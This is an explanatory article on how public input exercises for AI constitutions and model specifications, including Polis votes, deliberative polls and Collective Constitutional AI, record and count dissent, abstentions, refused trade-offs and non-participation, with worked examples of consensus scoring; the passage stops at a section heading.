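# Dissent, Abstention and Rejection of the Question in Public Input on AI Values

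## How the public is asked about AI values, and the ways people decline to answer as asked

Public input on AI values is the practice of asking the public how AI systems should behave and using the answers to write or revise the rules that developers train those systems to follow. AI companies, governments and research groups do this through surveys, online voting, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. Any such exercise is a *public input process*.

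Many participants answer the question as asked. Others press "pass", refuse to say which of two values should win, object to the question, or say that nobody should build the system. Some invitees never reply. An organiser combining a thousand answers into one result has to decide how to handle each of these responses, and the usual tools record several of them the same way.

### Constitutions and model specifications

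In AI development, a *constitution* is a written set of principles that a developer uses to shape a model's behaviour. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured statement of the values and limits a system should respect, including which should come first when they conflict. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document a model specification, or Model Spec.

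The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. In the original version, the model first revises its own draft answers against excerpts from the constitution and is trained on the revisions. Then a grader model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and those choices supply the reward for further training. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people who compare answers, and the values stay implicit in many thousands of separate choices.

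Constitutions and specifications differ in form and intended reader. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It wrote the document primarily for the model and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. OpenAI wrote its Model Spec primarily for people and gave each rule an authority level, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A small set of hard rules apply to everyone, while users and developers can override a larger set of defaults.

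According to the law paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public can understand and debate a written list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* gives a similar reason for that organisation's interest in the method, and adds that AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Developers also have misgivings about their own position, which Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* described as an "outsized role" in selecting values. Countries that build their own models have a further motive. Beltoft and colleagues, who use Denmark as their running example, argue that a national model without its own constitution will at best inherit the norms of the large commercial providers.

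So far the companies have kept the final say. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves it. Anthropic sought comments on its 2026 constitution from outside experts and earlier Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's site, objects that such a comprehensive document appears to resolve questions that should stay open to public deliberation. This affects public input because developers tend not to ask the public about issues they treat as resolved. Those issues become part of the *frame*, which consists of the question, the permitted answers and the earlier decisions that a process takes as given.

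### The main formats

Researchers can ask people to rank a model's replies to a prompt, then infer general rules from the rankings. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four pre-selected replies to each prompt and explained their choices. With this method, participants don't have to read a long specification, but they may never see the rules that researchers derive from their answers.

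Polis is an open-source online platform where people vote on short statements, using a procedure that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*. An organiser writes a prompt and can add a few initial "seed" statements. Participants vote agree, disagree or pass on one statement at a time, in semi-random order. They can also submit their own statements, which must be under 140 characters, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page. The software groups people who vote alike, then reports which statements divide the groups and which find support in all of them. Participants cannot reply directly to one another because structured replies leave trolls no way to provoke an answer, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*. The restriction also suits the algorithms, which need each vote as 1, 0 or −1 (Computational Democracy Project, *Votes*).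 Participants cannot vote on the prompt itself, but those who think it misguided can say so in a statement, which others may or may not see.

Opinion polls reach many people quickly, but *AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, notes that they typically cover a small number of judgments, allow no discussion, and can depend heavily on how questions are worded. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll* in 1988 to add information and discussion. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, a random, representative sample first answers a questionnaire. Participants then receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions they have developed to competing experts and political leaders. Finally, they answer the original questions again. The organisers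 take the changes in their answers to represent the conclusions the wider public would reach if it had the same chance to learn and discuss.

AI companies and researchers have taken up deliberative polling. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on AI regulation. According to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. A month later 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that six companies took part and that outside academics and non-profit groups vetted the briefing materials. Because the closing questionnaire repeats the opening one, an objection that participants form during the discussions appears in the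 before-and-after figures only if the organisers had already written a question about it.

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents chosen by lottery to make recommendations. Organisers usually balance the lottery by characteristics such as age and sex. An assembly often has 100 to 150 members and meets over several weekends. Members hear from experts, interest groups and campaigners, deliberate with the help of facilitators, and settle their recommendations by consensus or vote. A citizens' jury is much the same but smaller. Members can shape the text of their recommendations, so they have more room than survey respondents to amend the question, though the commissioning body normally sets the topic.

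Governments use related designs. In August 2026 the South Korean government chose the AI transition as one of that year's topics for public deliberation (news report by 정, 2026, *AI·상생·일자리…올해 '숙의공론화' 안건으로 선정*). Citizens and experts were to meet in September and October and produce a policy proposal in early November. They were asked how to protect basic rights and spread the gains during the transition, so the transition itself was taken as given.

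### Where answers drop out

All of these formats have the same six stages: recruiting, framing, eliciting, cleaning, aggregating and deciding. The order can vary, and organisers often write the question before recruiting people to answer it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer chain, from choosing a target population to training a model. Every stage involves choices, and Beltoft and colleagues point out that these are value choices that no public may have authorised. Organisers could ask people how they want to be consulted, but would first have to choose a method for asking them.

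People who decline the invitation at recruitment are left out of the data, and so are their reasons. Screening can exclude others. To keep answers on topic, Anthropic admitted only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI. A process like this will probably miss some of those who avoid the technology on principle.

The framing of a question can exclude opposition, or rejection of the question itself, before anyone answers. One guiding question of Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was "How should AI agents be used?", to which "they should not" is an awkward reply. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in a system's development at which the public could have a say. The first is whether anyone should develop and deploy the system in a given setting, followed by data, labels, model design and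 training objectives. A process that starts with questions about behaviour skips that first decision or treats it as already made. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a wider framing, a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development, where "slower" would be an ordinary answer.

The format of a question limits which answers can be recorded. Without a "pass" or "don't know" option, participants have no way to record an abstention. Requiring a ranking hides a participant's refusal to trade off, because any ranking looks like a preference. A single option can also cover different responses. A participants' guide from the climate campaign Extinction Rebellion describes the third option on Polis as "Pass" or "Unsure", but a person can pass on a statement while being sure what is wrong with it.

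Cleaning removes material that the organiser considers unusable. Polis moderators may remove statements they deem off-topic or abusive. Because the organiser chooses the topic, a statement attacking the prompt risks removal as off-topic in a way that a statement answering it does not. Small and colleagues also report that Polis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because these people would otherwise clump in the middle of the opinion map. This is a sensible fix, but it also excludes from the map someone who votes on three statements, dislikes where the exercise is heading and leaves.

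Dissent is most at risk when an *aggregation rule* turns many individual answers into one result. Under a majority rule or a fixed threshold, the losing answer stays in the data but drops out of the result. On Polis, abstentions can also keep a statement from people who might have judged it, because the platform shows a statement less often as the share of passes on it rises.

The organiser may still set aside whatever input remains at the deciding stage. OpenAI, for example, adopted some of the changes that came out of its study, deferred others and set others aside. Beltoft and colleagues borrow a distinction from the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein between consulting people, with no obligation to act on what they say, and sharing power with them. They think consultation can be legitimate, provided the organiser says plainly that it is consultation.

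They also propose that a constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open). A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the primary wording. To count as contested, a disagreement must persist after informed deliberation, be shared by a constituency rather than held only by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. This would preserve a good deal of dissent, but not the view of a lone dissenter or the response of someone who abstained for lack of information.

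### Six responses

*Dissent* is an answer that accepts the question as asked but goes against the majority or the emerging result. The same answer might have won with a different sample.

*Abstention* means taking part but giving no position on an item, for example by voting "pass". The definition covers only what people do, not their reasons. They may pass out of ignorance, indifference or a feeling that the matter is other people's business.

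*Refusal to trade off* is declining to say how much of one value to give up for another. The person may care a great deal about both. *Rejection of the framing* is the view that the question is the wrong one or rests on a false assumption. Asking whether the two values really conflict in the case at hand helps to tell these responses apart. Someone who refuses the trade-off can agree that the values conflict and still decline to say how much of either to give up, while someone who rejects the framing may say that there is no conflict or that the real problem lies elsewhere.

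*Outright opposition* is the view that nobody should build or use the AI system at all. It resembles rejection of the framing because an opponent will usually reject questions about how the system should behave. If the organiser offers a better question, however, a person who objected to the framing may answer it, while an opponent of the system will keep objecting until asked whether it should exist.

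*Non-participation* covers declining the invitation, dropping out and boycotting the process.

The six responses can overlap, because opposition and rejection of the framing are views that people can act on by abstaining or not participating. An opponent of the technology may boycott the process, press "pass" throughout, or stay and vote "disagree" on everything. No recorded answer is therefore enough to tell which of the six responses led to it.

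### One question put to six people

Suppose a company asks, "Should a chatbot for lonely people be warm or candid?" and most participants lean towards warmth. On a platform like Polis, participants might instead vote on the statement "The chatbot should put warmth before candour." Six imaginary people are invited to take part.

| Person | What the person thinks | Response | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
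| Agnes | It should be candid, because comfort that hides the truth does not last. | Dissent | Disagree |
| Boris | He has never used a chatbot and has no view. | Abstention | Pass |
| Clara | Both matter, and she will not say how much candour to give up for warmth. | Refusal to trade off | Pass or disagree |
| Dora | The question is mistaken, because candour from a friend is a form of warmth. | Rejection of the framing | Pass or disagree |
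| Emil | No company should sell lonely people a machine for company. | Outright opposition | Pass or disagree |
| Farah | She distrusts the company and deletes the invitation. | Non-participation | Nothing |

If Clara, Dora and Emil all choose "disagree", the tally is four disagreements, one pass and one person missing. An analyst could easily read that as strong support for candour, which only Agnes wants. If the three hold the same opinions but pass instead, Agnes looks isolated and everyone else looks undecided.

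Blanks are also hard to interpret. Boris, Clara, Dora and Emil can each leave one by passing, Farah by not taking part, and other participants by never seeing the statement. The vote chart in the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* shows both passes and unseen statements in yellow, so Clara's considered refusal looks the same as a statement she never saw. The underlying data use a zero for a pass and an empty cell for an unseen statement, but a zero doesn't distinguish between the different states of mind of the four people who passed.

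Adding the reverse statement, "The chatbot should put candour before warmth", helps a little. Agnes agrees with it, while Clara, Dora and Emil can disagree with both statements to make clear that they are not asking for candour to come first. To tell those three apart, the organiser would need more statements, such as "These two values do not conflict" or "Nobody should build this chatbot". Dora or Emil could submit such a statement, but a moderator would have to approve it.

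A ranking exercise can record dissent and abstention as if they were preferences. Say the company shows four replies, from very gentle to very blunt, to a user who asks why his sister has stopped calling. Agnes puts the blunt one on top. Boris might leave the replies in the order he found them, and Emil might favour whichever reply sends the user to another human being. If the form requires a complete ranking, Clara and Dora have to supply one too. The file then holds five complete rankings, and only a written explanation, if the organiser asks for one and reads it, would show that some of them were not preferences about warmth and candour. In an assembly, the five could give their reasons aloud and a note-taker could write them down. Farah's reasons would still be missing unless someone went back to ask the people who had not replied.

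## What an abstention means and how it is counted

Boris, in the example above, passes because he has never used a chatbot and has no view. Other people pass for other reasons, and a sensible organiser would want to know each person's reason.

Some people abstain because they don't know what a statement refers to or whether it is true, and they might form a view if someone explained it. Others understand the statement but have no opinion because they don't care about the outcome. Some have weighed both sides and found them about equal. Others think the decision is not theirs to make. A man without children, for example, may pass on a statement about how chatbots should talk to teenagers and leave it to parents. A pass can also be a protest against the statement or the whole exercise, as it might be for Dora or Emil.

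*Relevance of Negative Links in Graph Partitioning* (2015), a study of votes in the European Parliament, gives another reason for abstaining. Members may favour or oppose a text but face pressure from their party group or constituents to vote the other way, and abstaining lets them express that conflict. An anonymous online vote should remove most of that pressure, but a show of hands in a citizens' assembly may not.

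Briefing materials can help people who abstain because they lack knowledge, but will do little for those who are indifferent or evenly torn. People who defer to parents are proposing that parents decide instead, and people who abstain in protest want a different question or none. Polis records all of these abstentions the same way.

Passes are too common to ignore, and some participants pass far more often than others. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with about 6.5 million votes in total. The median participant passed on 9.5% of statements, but at least a quarter of participants never passed and one in ten passed on 47% or more.

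It also varies with the statement. Gelauff looked at 1,212 statements that moderators rejected after at least ten people had voted on them. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower than for other statements in the same conversation with as many votes. Most of the difference came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which could be chance. Moderators typically reject statements that are unclear, off-topic or repetitive, so some people probably passed because of how the statement was written.

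### "Don't know" in survey research

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. In well-known experiments described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser randomly assigned people to answer the same question with or without an explicit "no opinion" option. Including it typically raised the share giving no opinion by around 20 percentage points. They also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill so obscure that hardly any respondent could have known of it. Roughly three in ten people gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer "don't know", compared with one in ten when the interviewer did. Leaving out the option can therefore lead people to give opinions they did not hold before the interview.

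Always offering a "no opinion" option has a drawback, because many people who choose it could report an opinion but would rather save the effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reached this conclusion in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), which draws on nine experiments in household surveys. The option appealed most to people with less education, and people chose it more often late in a questionnaire. It did not make the remaining answers more reliable. A Polis participant may face dozens of statements in a row, so some passes there are probably due to fatigue.

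"Don't know" can also conceal an unpopular view. The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999) that some Americans who opposed government action to integrate schools said "don't know" to avoid giving an answer that might sound racist. Polls that left these people out overstated support for integration. Leaving out abstainers avoids this bias only if any opinions they hold resemble everyone else's.

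An explicit option therefore screens out some invented opinions but also loses some real ones. Organisers could recover some of these by asking people why they passed and offering the reasons above as answers. The extra question would make passing more work, and tired participants might start voting at random to avoid it. Asking it after only a random tenth of passes would limit this problem and still show which reasons are common.

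### "No opinion" in deliberative polls on AI

Organisers of deliberative polls expect some people without a view to form one during the discussions. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a poll on AI chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. Percentages like these do not show how much of the rise came from sceptics changing their minds and how much from undecided people forming a view.

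The next such forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* charts the forum's results as the percentage in favour of each proposal. To interpret these percentages, a reader has to know whether people with no opinion were counted in the total.

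The choice of base can reverse the apparent effect of deliberation. Suppose 100 people start with 50 in favour of a proposal, 30 against and 20 with no opinion. After the discussions, the 20 split evenly between for and against, and nobody else changes their answer. Support has risen from 50% to 60% of all participants, but fallen from 62.5% to 60% of those with an opinion. A table showing how many people moved from each answer to each other answer would prevent the confusion.

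### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented case of abstention in public input on AI values comes from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. Its aim was to train a model on a constitution drawn from the public instead of one written by Anthropic's staff.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum, screening for familiarity with generative AI. They sought a sample that matched the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance it by race, which PureSpectrum's tools did not track. A web page told participants that AI researchers would use the process to produce rules for training a chatbot. Participants then voted on statements in Polis, where the third option read "Pass / Unsure".

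The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They changed the platform to require participants to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before adding their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. The software found two opinion groups.

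To decide which statements belonged in the new constitution, the researchers ranked them by *group-aware consensus*, a score that multiplies a statement's rates of agreement across opinion groups. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. No particular score marked sufficient public support, so the researchers counted the distinct ideas in the existing constitution, found 95, and went down the public ranking until they had 95 ideas there too, which put the threshold at 0.723.

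They said they made this choice because training was more likely to work if the new constitution resembled the old one in length and density. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced the 75 principles listed in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. These principles put more weight on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's own constitution did, and the two documents overlapped by about half.

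The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the publicly informed one showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The exercise succeeded as a demonstration that public statements could be turned into training material. How well the 75 principles represent what the participants wanted depends largely on the scoring.

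Huang and colleagues excluded statements such as "AI should not give advice" and "AI should have emotion" because of low overall agreement. Low agreement can come from many disagreements or many passes, and they published these examples without vote counts.

### How a pass affects the consensus score

Small and colleagues define the score in two steps. For each opinion group, they estimate the probability that a member agrees with the statement:

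P(agree) = (1 + number of agree votes in the group) / (2 + number of all votes in the group)

The estimates for all the groups are then multiplied together. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted, and have little effect once many people have.

Polis records a pass as a zero rather than a blank, so it counts toward the group's total votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the same rule, which divides the number of agreements by the total number of votes. A pass therefore adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, just as a disagreement does.

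Suppose a statement draws 80 agreements, 5 disagreements and 15 passes in group A, and 85 agreements, 5 disagreements and 10 passes in group B. With passes counted and without the small correction, the agreement rates are 0.80 and 0.85, and the score is 0.68, below the 0.723 threshold. If the analyst drops the passes, the rates become 80/85 and 85/90, both about 0.94, and the score rises to 0.89, above the threshold. With the correction, the scores are 0.67 and 0.87, so the outcomes are the same.

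This comparison holds the threshold fixed, but the researchers set it by rank. Dropping passes would have raised the score of every statement that had any, so the threshold would have risen too. Statements with unusually many passes would have moved up the ranking and displaced others. The constitution would have stayed about the same length, but some of its statements would have been different.

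With two groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach 0.723. If 15% of each group passes and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, so the statement narrowly fails even though nobody disagreed.

The penalty grows with the number of groups. If a tenth of every group passes and nobody disagrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. The number of groups is rather unstable. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, each time starting from the previous grouping. When Gelauff regrouped participants from the final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, and it usually rose. So a statement can lose its place because of how the software happened to divide the participants.

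There is a decent argument for keeping passes in the denominator. A public constitution claims public support, and 80% agreement is the same level of support whether the rest disagreed or passed. A principle that half the participants could not understand does not have their support, even if nobody opposed it. But the score also has another purpose. The Computational Democracy Project explains that multiplication lets a small group united in opposition stop a statement that everyone else supports. The same arithmetic lets a group block a statement when its members are merely unsure.

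### How a pass affects the polarization index

Huang and colleagues also calculated a *polarization index* for each statement, to measure how evenly it divided people. The index is 1 minus the absolute difference between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split gives 1 and unanimous agreement gives 0. For an adjusted version, they multiplied the index by the share of votes that were not passes, reasoning that passes indicate neutrality or indecision and so dilute polarization.

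If 40 people agree with a statement, 40 disagree and 20 pass, the index is 1 and the adjusted index is 0.8. In the example above, with both groups combined, the index is about 0.23 and the adjusted index is about 0.20. Without the passes, the index would be about 0.11. Counting the 25 passes makes the statement look more divisive because it narrows the gap between the shares who agree and disagree. The adjustment reverses only about a quarter of the resulting increase in the index.

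The adjustment is reasonable as a measure of open conflict. It changes the index for a statement on which everyone passed from 1, the score for an even split, to 0, which is also the score for complete agreement. The median index in the study was 0.25 before adjustment and 0.23 after. Huang and colleagues cite both the adjusted index and the consensus scores as signs that participants broadly agreed. The consensus scores are better evidence because a high score requires people to actually agree.

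Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements tended to draw "Pass / Unsure" votes. They cite limits of scope and note that their anonymised data are open for others to use. A useful analysis would begin with the statements that fell below the cut-off but would rise above it if passes were left out of the ranking. Reading them might show whether people found them unclear, trivial or wrongly framed.

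### Passes and the order of statements

Passes also affect how often Polis shows a statement. The software gives each statement a priority weight based on its agreement rate, its pass rate, how sharply it separates participants, and how new it is.

Under the formula that Gelauff took from the source code, a new statement whose first five votes are all passes has 1/36 the weight of one with five disagreements and about 1/1,300 the weight of one with five agreements, if the statements separate participants equally well. A pass reduces a statement's exposure more than a disagreement does because it raises the pass rate as well as lowering the agreement rate, and the software squares the combined effect.

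This weighting is sensible when early passes reveal a garbled statement, because fewer people then have to read it. But the first five people may have passed because they were tired or unfamiliar with the subject. Gelauff warns that a statement passed over early may rarely be shown to anyone else. The weighting was in force from 2018 until March 2025, when a bug made every statement equally likely to appear, and it was restored in July 2026. Conversations from the sixteen months without it could help show how many statements normally go largely unseen because of early passes.

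### Later exercises

Roughly 1,000 participants from 19 countries gave both rankings and ratings in OpenAI's collective alignment study, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. A rating's sign shows whether the participant wants the model to meet the criterion or avoid it, and its size shows how much the participant cares. A rating of zero is therefore the nearest thing to an abstention.

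To score a criterion in the full dataset, the researchers multiply its average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. If ten people each rate a criterion 8, it contributes about 14 points before further scaling. If ten more people rate it zero, the average halves and the contribution falls to about 8.5, so indifference reduces a criterion's influence without turning it negative. If the second ten rate it −8 instead, the contribution is zero, the same as if all twenty had rated it zero. A bitter dispute and general indifference can therefore produce the same average, but readers can tell them apart using the individual ratings, which OpenAI released.

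When Hitzig and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted people's preferences, they instead left out any pair of replies that a participant had ranked as equal. Their finding that the higher-scoring reply won a little over 60% of the time therefore applies only to people who had a preference between the two.

A much smaller exercise shows the benefit of publishing passes. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports on a Polis conversation among 61 people at a conference in Oxford. One statement predicted that new AI data centres in Oxfordshire would create good jobs for local people. It drew 39% agreement, 25% disagreement and 36% passes, so 61% of those who took a side agreed. The organisers list it among six statements that divided the three opinion groups, but agreement hardly varied between the groups, at 38%, 42% and 33%. Lack of knowledge is a likelier explanation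 for the passes, since the statement is a forecast about the local labour market.

Another statement would have barred companies from replacing workers with AI unless they helped them into new roles. Overall, 43% agreed, close to the figure for data centres, and only 14% passed. Agreement by group was 6%, 67% and 86%. The two statements look similar if you see only their overall agreement rates. With about 28 votes per statement the percentages are rough, but the contrast is too large to be due to rounding.

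### Quorums and the no-show paradox

Elsewhere in politics, formal rules determine the effect of abstaining. A *participation quorum* makes a vote valid only if enough people take part. An *approval quorum* requires the votes in favour to reach some share of everyone entitled to vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The consensus score works much like an approval quorum within each opinion group, except that it counts agreement as a share of everyone who voted on the statement, including those who passed.

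Under rules Facebook introduced in 2009, a user vote on its policies bound the company only if 30% of active users took part. In a vote in December 2012, close to nine in ten voters opposed the company's proposed changes, which included an end to such votes. About 670,000 people had voted, far short of the quorum of roughly 300 million, so Facebook treated the result as advisory and went ahead. The quorum rule meant that a billion people not voting, most of whom had probably never noticed the vote, counted for more than the large majority of voters who opposed the changes.

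Quorums also give opponents a reason to stay home. Suppose a vote is valid only if 50 out of 100 people take part. If 30 supporters and 19 opponents turn up, the vote is void. If one more opponent arrives, the quorum is met and the proposal passes 30 to 20. Italy has had this problem for decades, because a referendum to repeal a law there is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. In June 2025 majorities voted yes on all five questions, but all five failed because turnout was about 30%. Some of those who stayed away had no interest in the matter and others were following the advice of politicians who opposed repeal, but the turnout figure doesn't distinguish between them.

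People can do better by staying home even without a quorum. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn and the political scientist Steven Brams called this the *no-show paradox* in 1983. It affects instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the options, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes pass to each voter's next choice. Say 100 people rank three draft rules for the lonely person's chatbot:

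| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Warm | Mixed | Candid |
| 29 | Mixed | Warm | Candid |
| 30 | Candid | Mixed | Warm |

Mixed drops out with 29 first places, its votes go to Warm, and Warm beats Candid by 70 to 30. That is the worst result for the 30 people who put Candid first. Two of them could have got a result they preferred by not voting. Candid would then have dropped out with 28 first places, its votes would have gone to Mixed, and Mixed would have beaten Warm by 57 to 41.

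The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and enough voters, the paradox can arise under every method that always elects an option that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. In practice, to exploit it, voters would need a very good idea of how everyone else will vote.

Group-aware consensus avoids the paradox as long as the opinion groups stay the same. An extra agreement always raises a statement's score, and an extra disagreement or pass always lowers it. A boycott can be an opponent's best tactic under a participation quorum, but on Polis she hurts the statement more by voting "disagree" or "pass", because leaving would shrink the denominator and raise the score. The groups depend on everyone's votes, however, so nobody can be sure how one more participant will change the final result.

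### Four ways to treat a pass

An analyst can drop passes, count them as "no", count them as neutral, or report them separately. In the worked case, with a threshold of 0.723, these treatments give the following results.

| Treatment | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the passes | 80/85 | 85/90 | 0.89 | Included |
| Count each as "no" | 80/100 | 85/100 | 0.68 | Excluded |
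| Count each as half an agreement | 87.5/100 | 90/100 | 0.79 | Included |
| Report separately | 80 agree, 5 disagree, 15 pass | 85 agree, 5 disagree, 10 pass | None | Left to the organiser |

Dropping passes is convenient, and it respects the wishes of people who have no view and want no influence. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) uses Polis data to test methods for choosing representative statements. It records each vote as agree, disagree or missing, with no separate value for a pass, and estimates the missing votes from patterns in the rest. *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model* (2020) merges abstentions with absences in votes of the French National Assembly. This probably had little effect on the results, since abstentions were about 4% of the votes cast and 85% of all possible votes were missing. Passes are more common on Polis, where neutral votes were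 16.4% of responses in the 18 conversations analysed in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025).

If passes are dropped, a statement with two agreements and ninety-eight passes would also get a perfect score before the small correction. An organiser who drops passes should therefore require a minimum number of people to have taken a position.

Counting a pass as "no" makes approval harder to reach, which suits a decision that ought to have positive support, such as adding a binding rule. But it poorly reflects what abstainers think. Researchers sometimes enter a "no" for missing votes as a pessimistic assumption. In the study of the 18 conversations, they did this to test their algorithms on a worst case. They also removed voters who approved of nothing, because no selection of statements could satisfy them. This is reasonable when comparing algorithms,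 but in a real consultation it would exclude someone like Emil, who might disagree with every statement on principle.

Counting a pass as neutral fits people with a balanced opinion. The European Parliament study used two measures of how similarly members voted. One counted an abstention as half an agreement with a vote for or against, and the other counted it as no opinion. The half-agreement measure is a poor fit for people who passed because they didn't know enough or wanted to protest, since it counts them as partly supporting a statement when they didn't. In the worked case, that added support is enough to put the statement over the threshold.

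An AI can guess how an abstainer would have voted and vote in their place. *Generative AI voting* (2024) tested AI representatives that do this, including in a vote on city projects. When they represented more than half of the abstainers, the results moved significantly closer to those with everyone voting, especially under aggregation methods designed for fairness. This could correct for abstentions by people who were too busy or tired to vote. It would make less sense for people who abstained in protest, because the AI would cast a vote they had chosen to withhold.

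Separate reporting keeps the most information and takes almost no extra work. Readers can apply whichever rule they think right and see when a statement lost support through confusion rather than opposition. It does not settle whether the statement goes into the constitution, so an organiser who has to decide still needs one of the other rules and should pick it before seeing the votes. The organiser can then apply the alternatives as well and list every statement whose inclusion depends on the rule used. If the worked case were real, its statement would be on that list, and it would be worth asking the 25 people who passed what they meant.

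## Refusing to trade one value against another

Clara, from the example of the chatbot for lonely people, refuses to trade warmth against candour. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have studied people who answer as she does, and they disagree about how seriously to take the refusal.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a value protected if people refuse to trade it off against other values, especially money. Someone with a protected value for ancient forest will say that nobody should fell it, whatever the benefits. Baron and Spranca found that people with such values often pay little attention to quantity, so that destroying a small wood seems about as wrong as destroying a large one. They also tend to apply the value to their own actions more than to results, so they feel a stronger duty to leave the forest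 alone than to stop other people from felling it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for a comparison between something people hold sacred and something ordinary, such as money or convenience. A *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other. In an experiment from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between the lives of two boys, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

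The number of people who refuse a trade-off probably depends on what the organiser asks them to weigh the value against. Most people asked how much of a teenager's privacy a chatbot should give up to prevent a suicide will see a painful choice and try to make it, but some will take offence if asked how much it should give up for faster replies.

Some protected values are less absolute than people say they are. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner found that people often relented after trying to think of exceptions, or when the threat to the protected value was small and unlikely. A "never" on a form could be a settled conviction or a first reaction, and an organiser can't tell which without asking further questions.

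### Equal, incomparable, or one value first

Take the user who asks the chatbot why his sister has stopped calling. Suppose Clara scores four possible replies out of ten:

| Reply | Warmth | Candour |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 10 | 1 |
| Gentle | 7 | 5 |
| Plain | 4 | 8 |
| Blunt | 1 | 9 |

A person who gives candour *lexical priority* compares the replies on candour and looks at warmth only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This person picks the blunt reply, and no amount of warmth will make up for a lost point of candour, but they can still rank any two replies.

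Clara can't rank the gentle and plain replies, perhaps because she thinks they are equally good. To find out, the organiser can improve the gentle reply a little, say by cutting a clumsy sentence, and check that Clara prefers the new version to the old one. If she thought the original replies were equally good, she would also prefer the improved reply to the plain one. If she still has no preference between those two, she finds the original replies *incomparable* rather than equally good.

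Philosophers call this the small-improvement test. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses it to distinguish hard choices from ties, and points out that incomparability holds between options, not values. Clara can weigh warmth against candour well enough to reject the blunt reply, and her refusal covers only the cases in the middle.

The test has limits, because someone who is merely unsure which reply is better can also fail to respond to a small improvement. A minority of philosophers think that all hard choices are like this, and that there is always a correct ranking which people don't know. If they are right, more information or more time might help Clara after all. By contrast, *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. Even so, some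 weights can be clearly wrong. A chatbot that gave up all its candour for a tiny gain in warmth would be hard to defend on either view.

### The exchange rate in preference training

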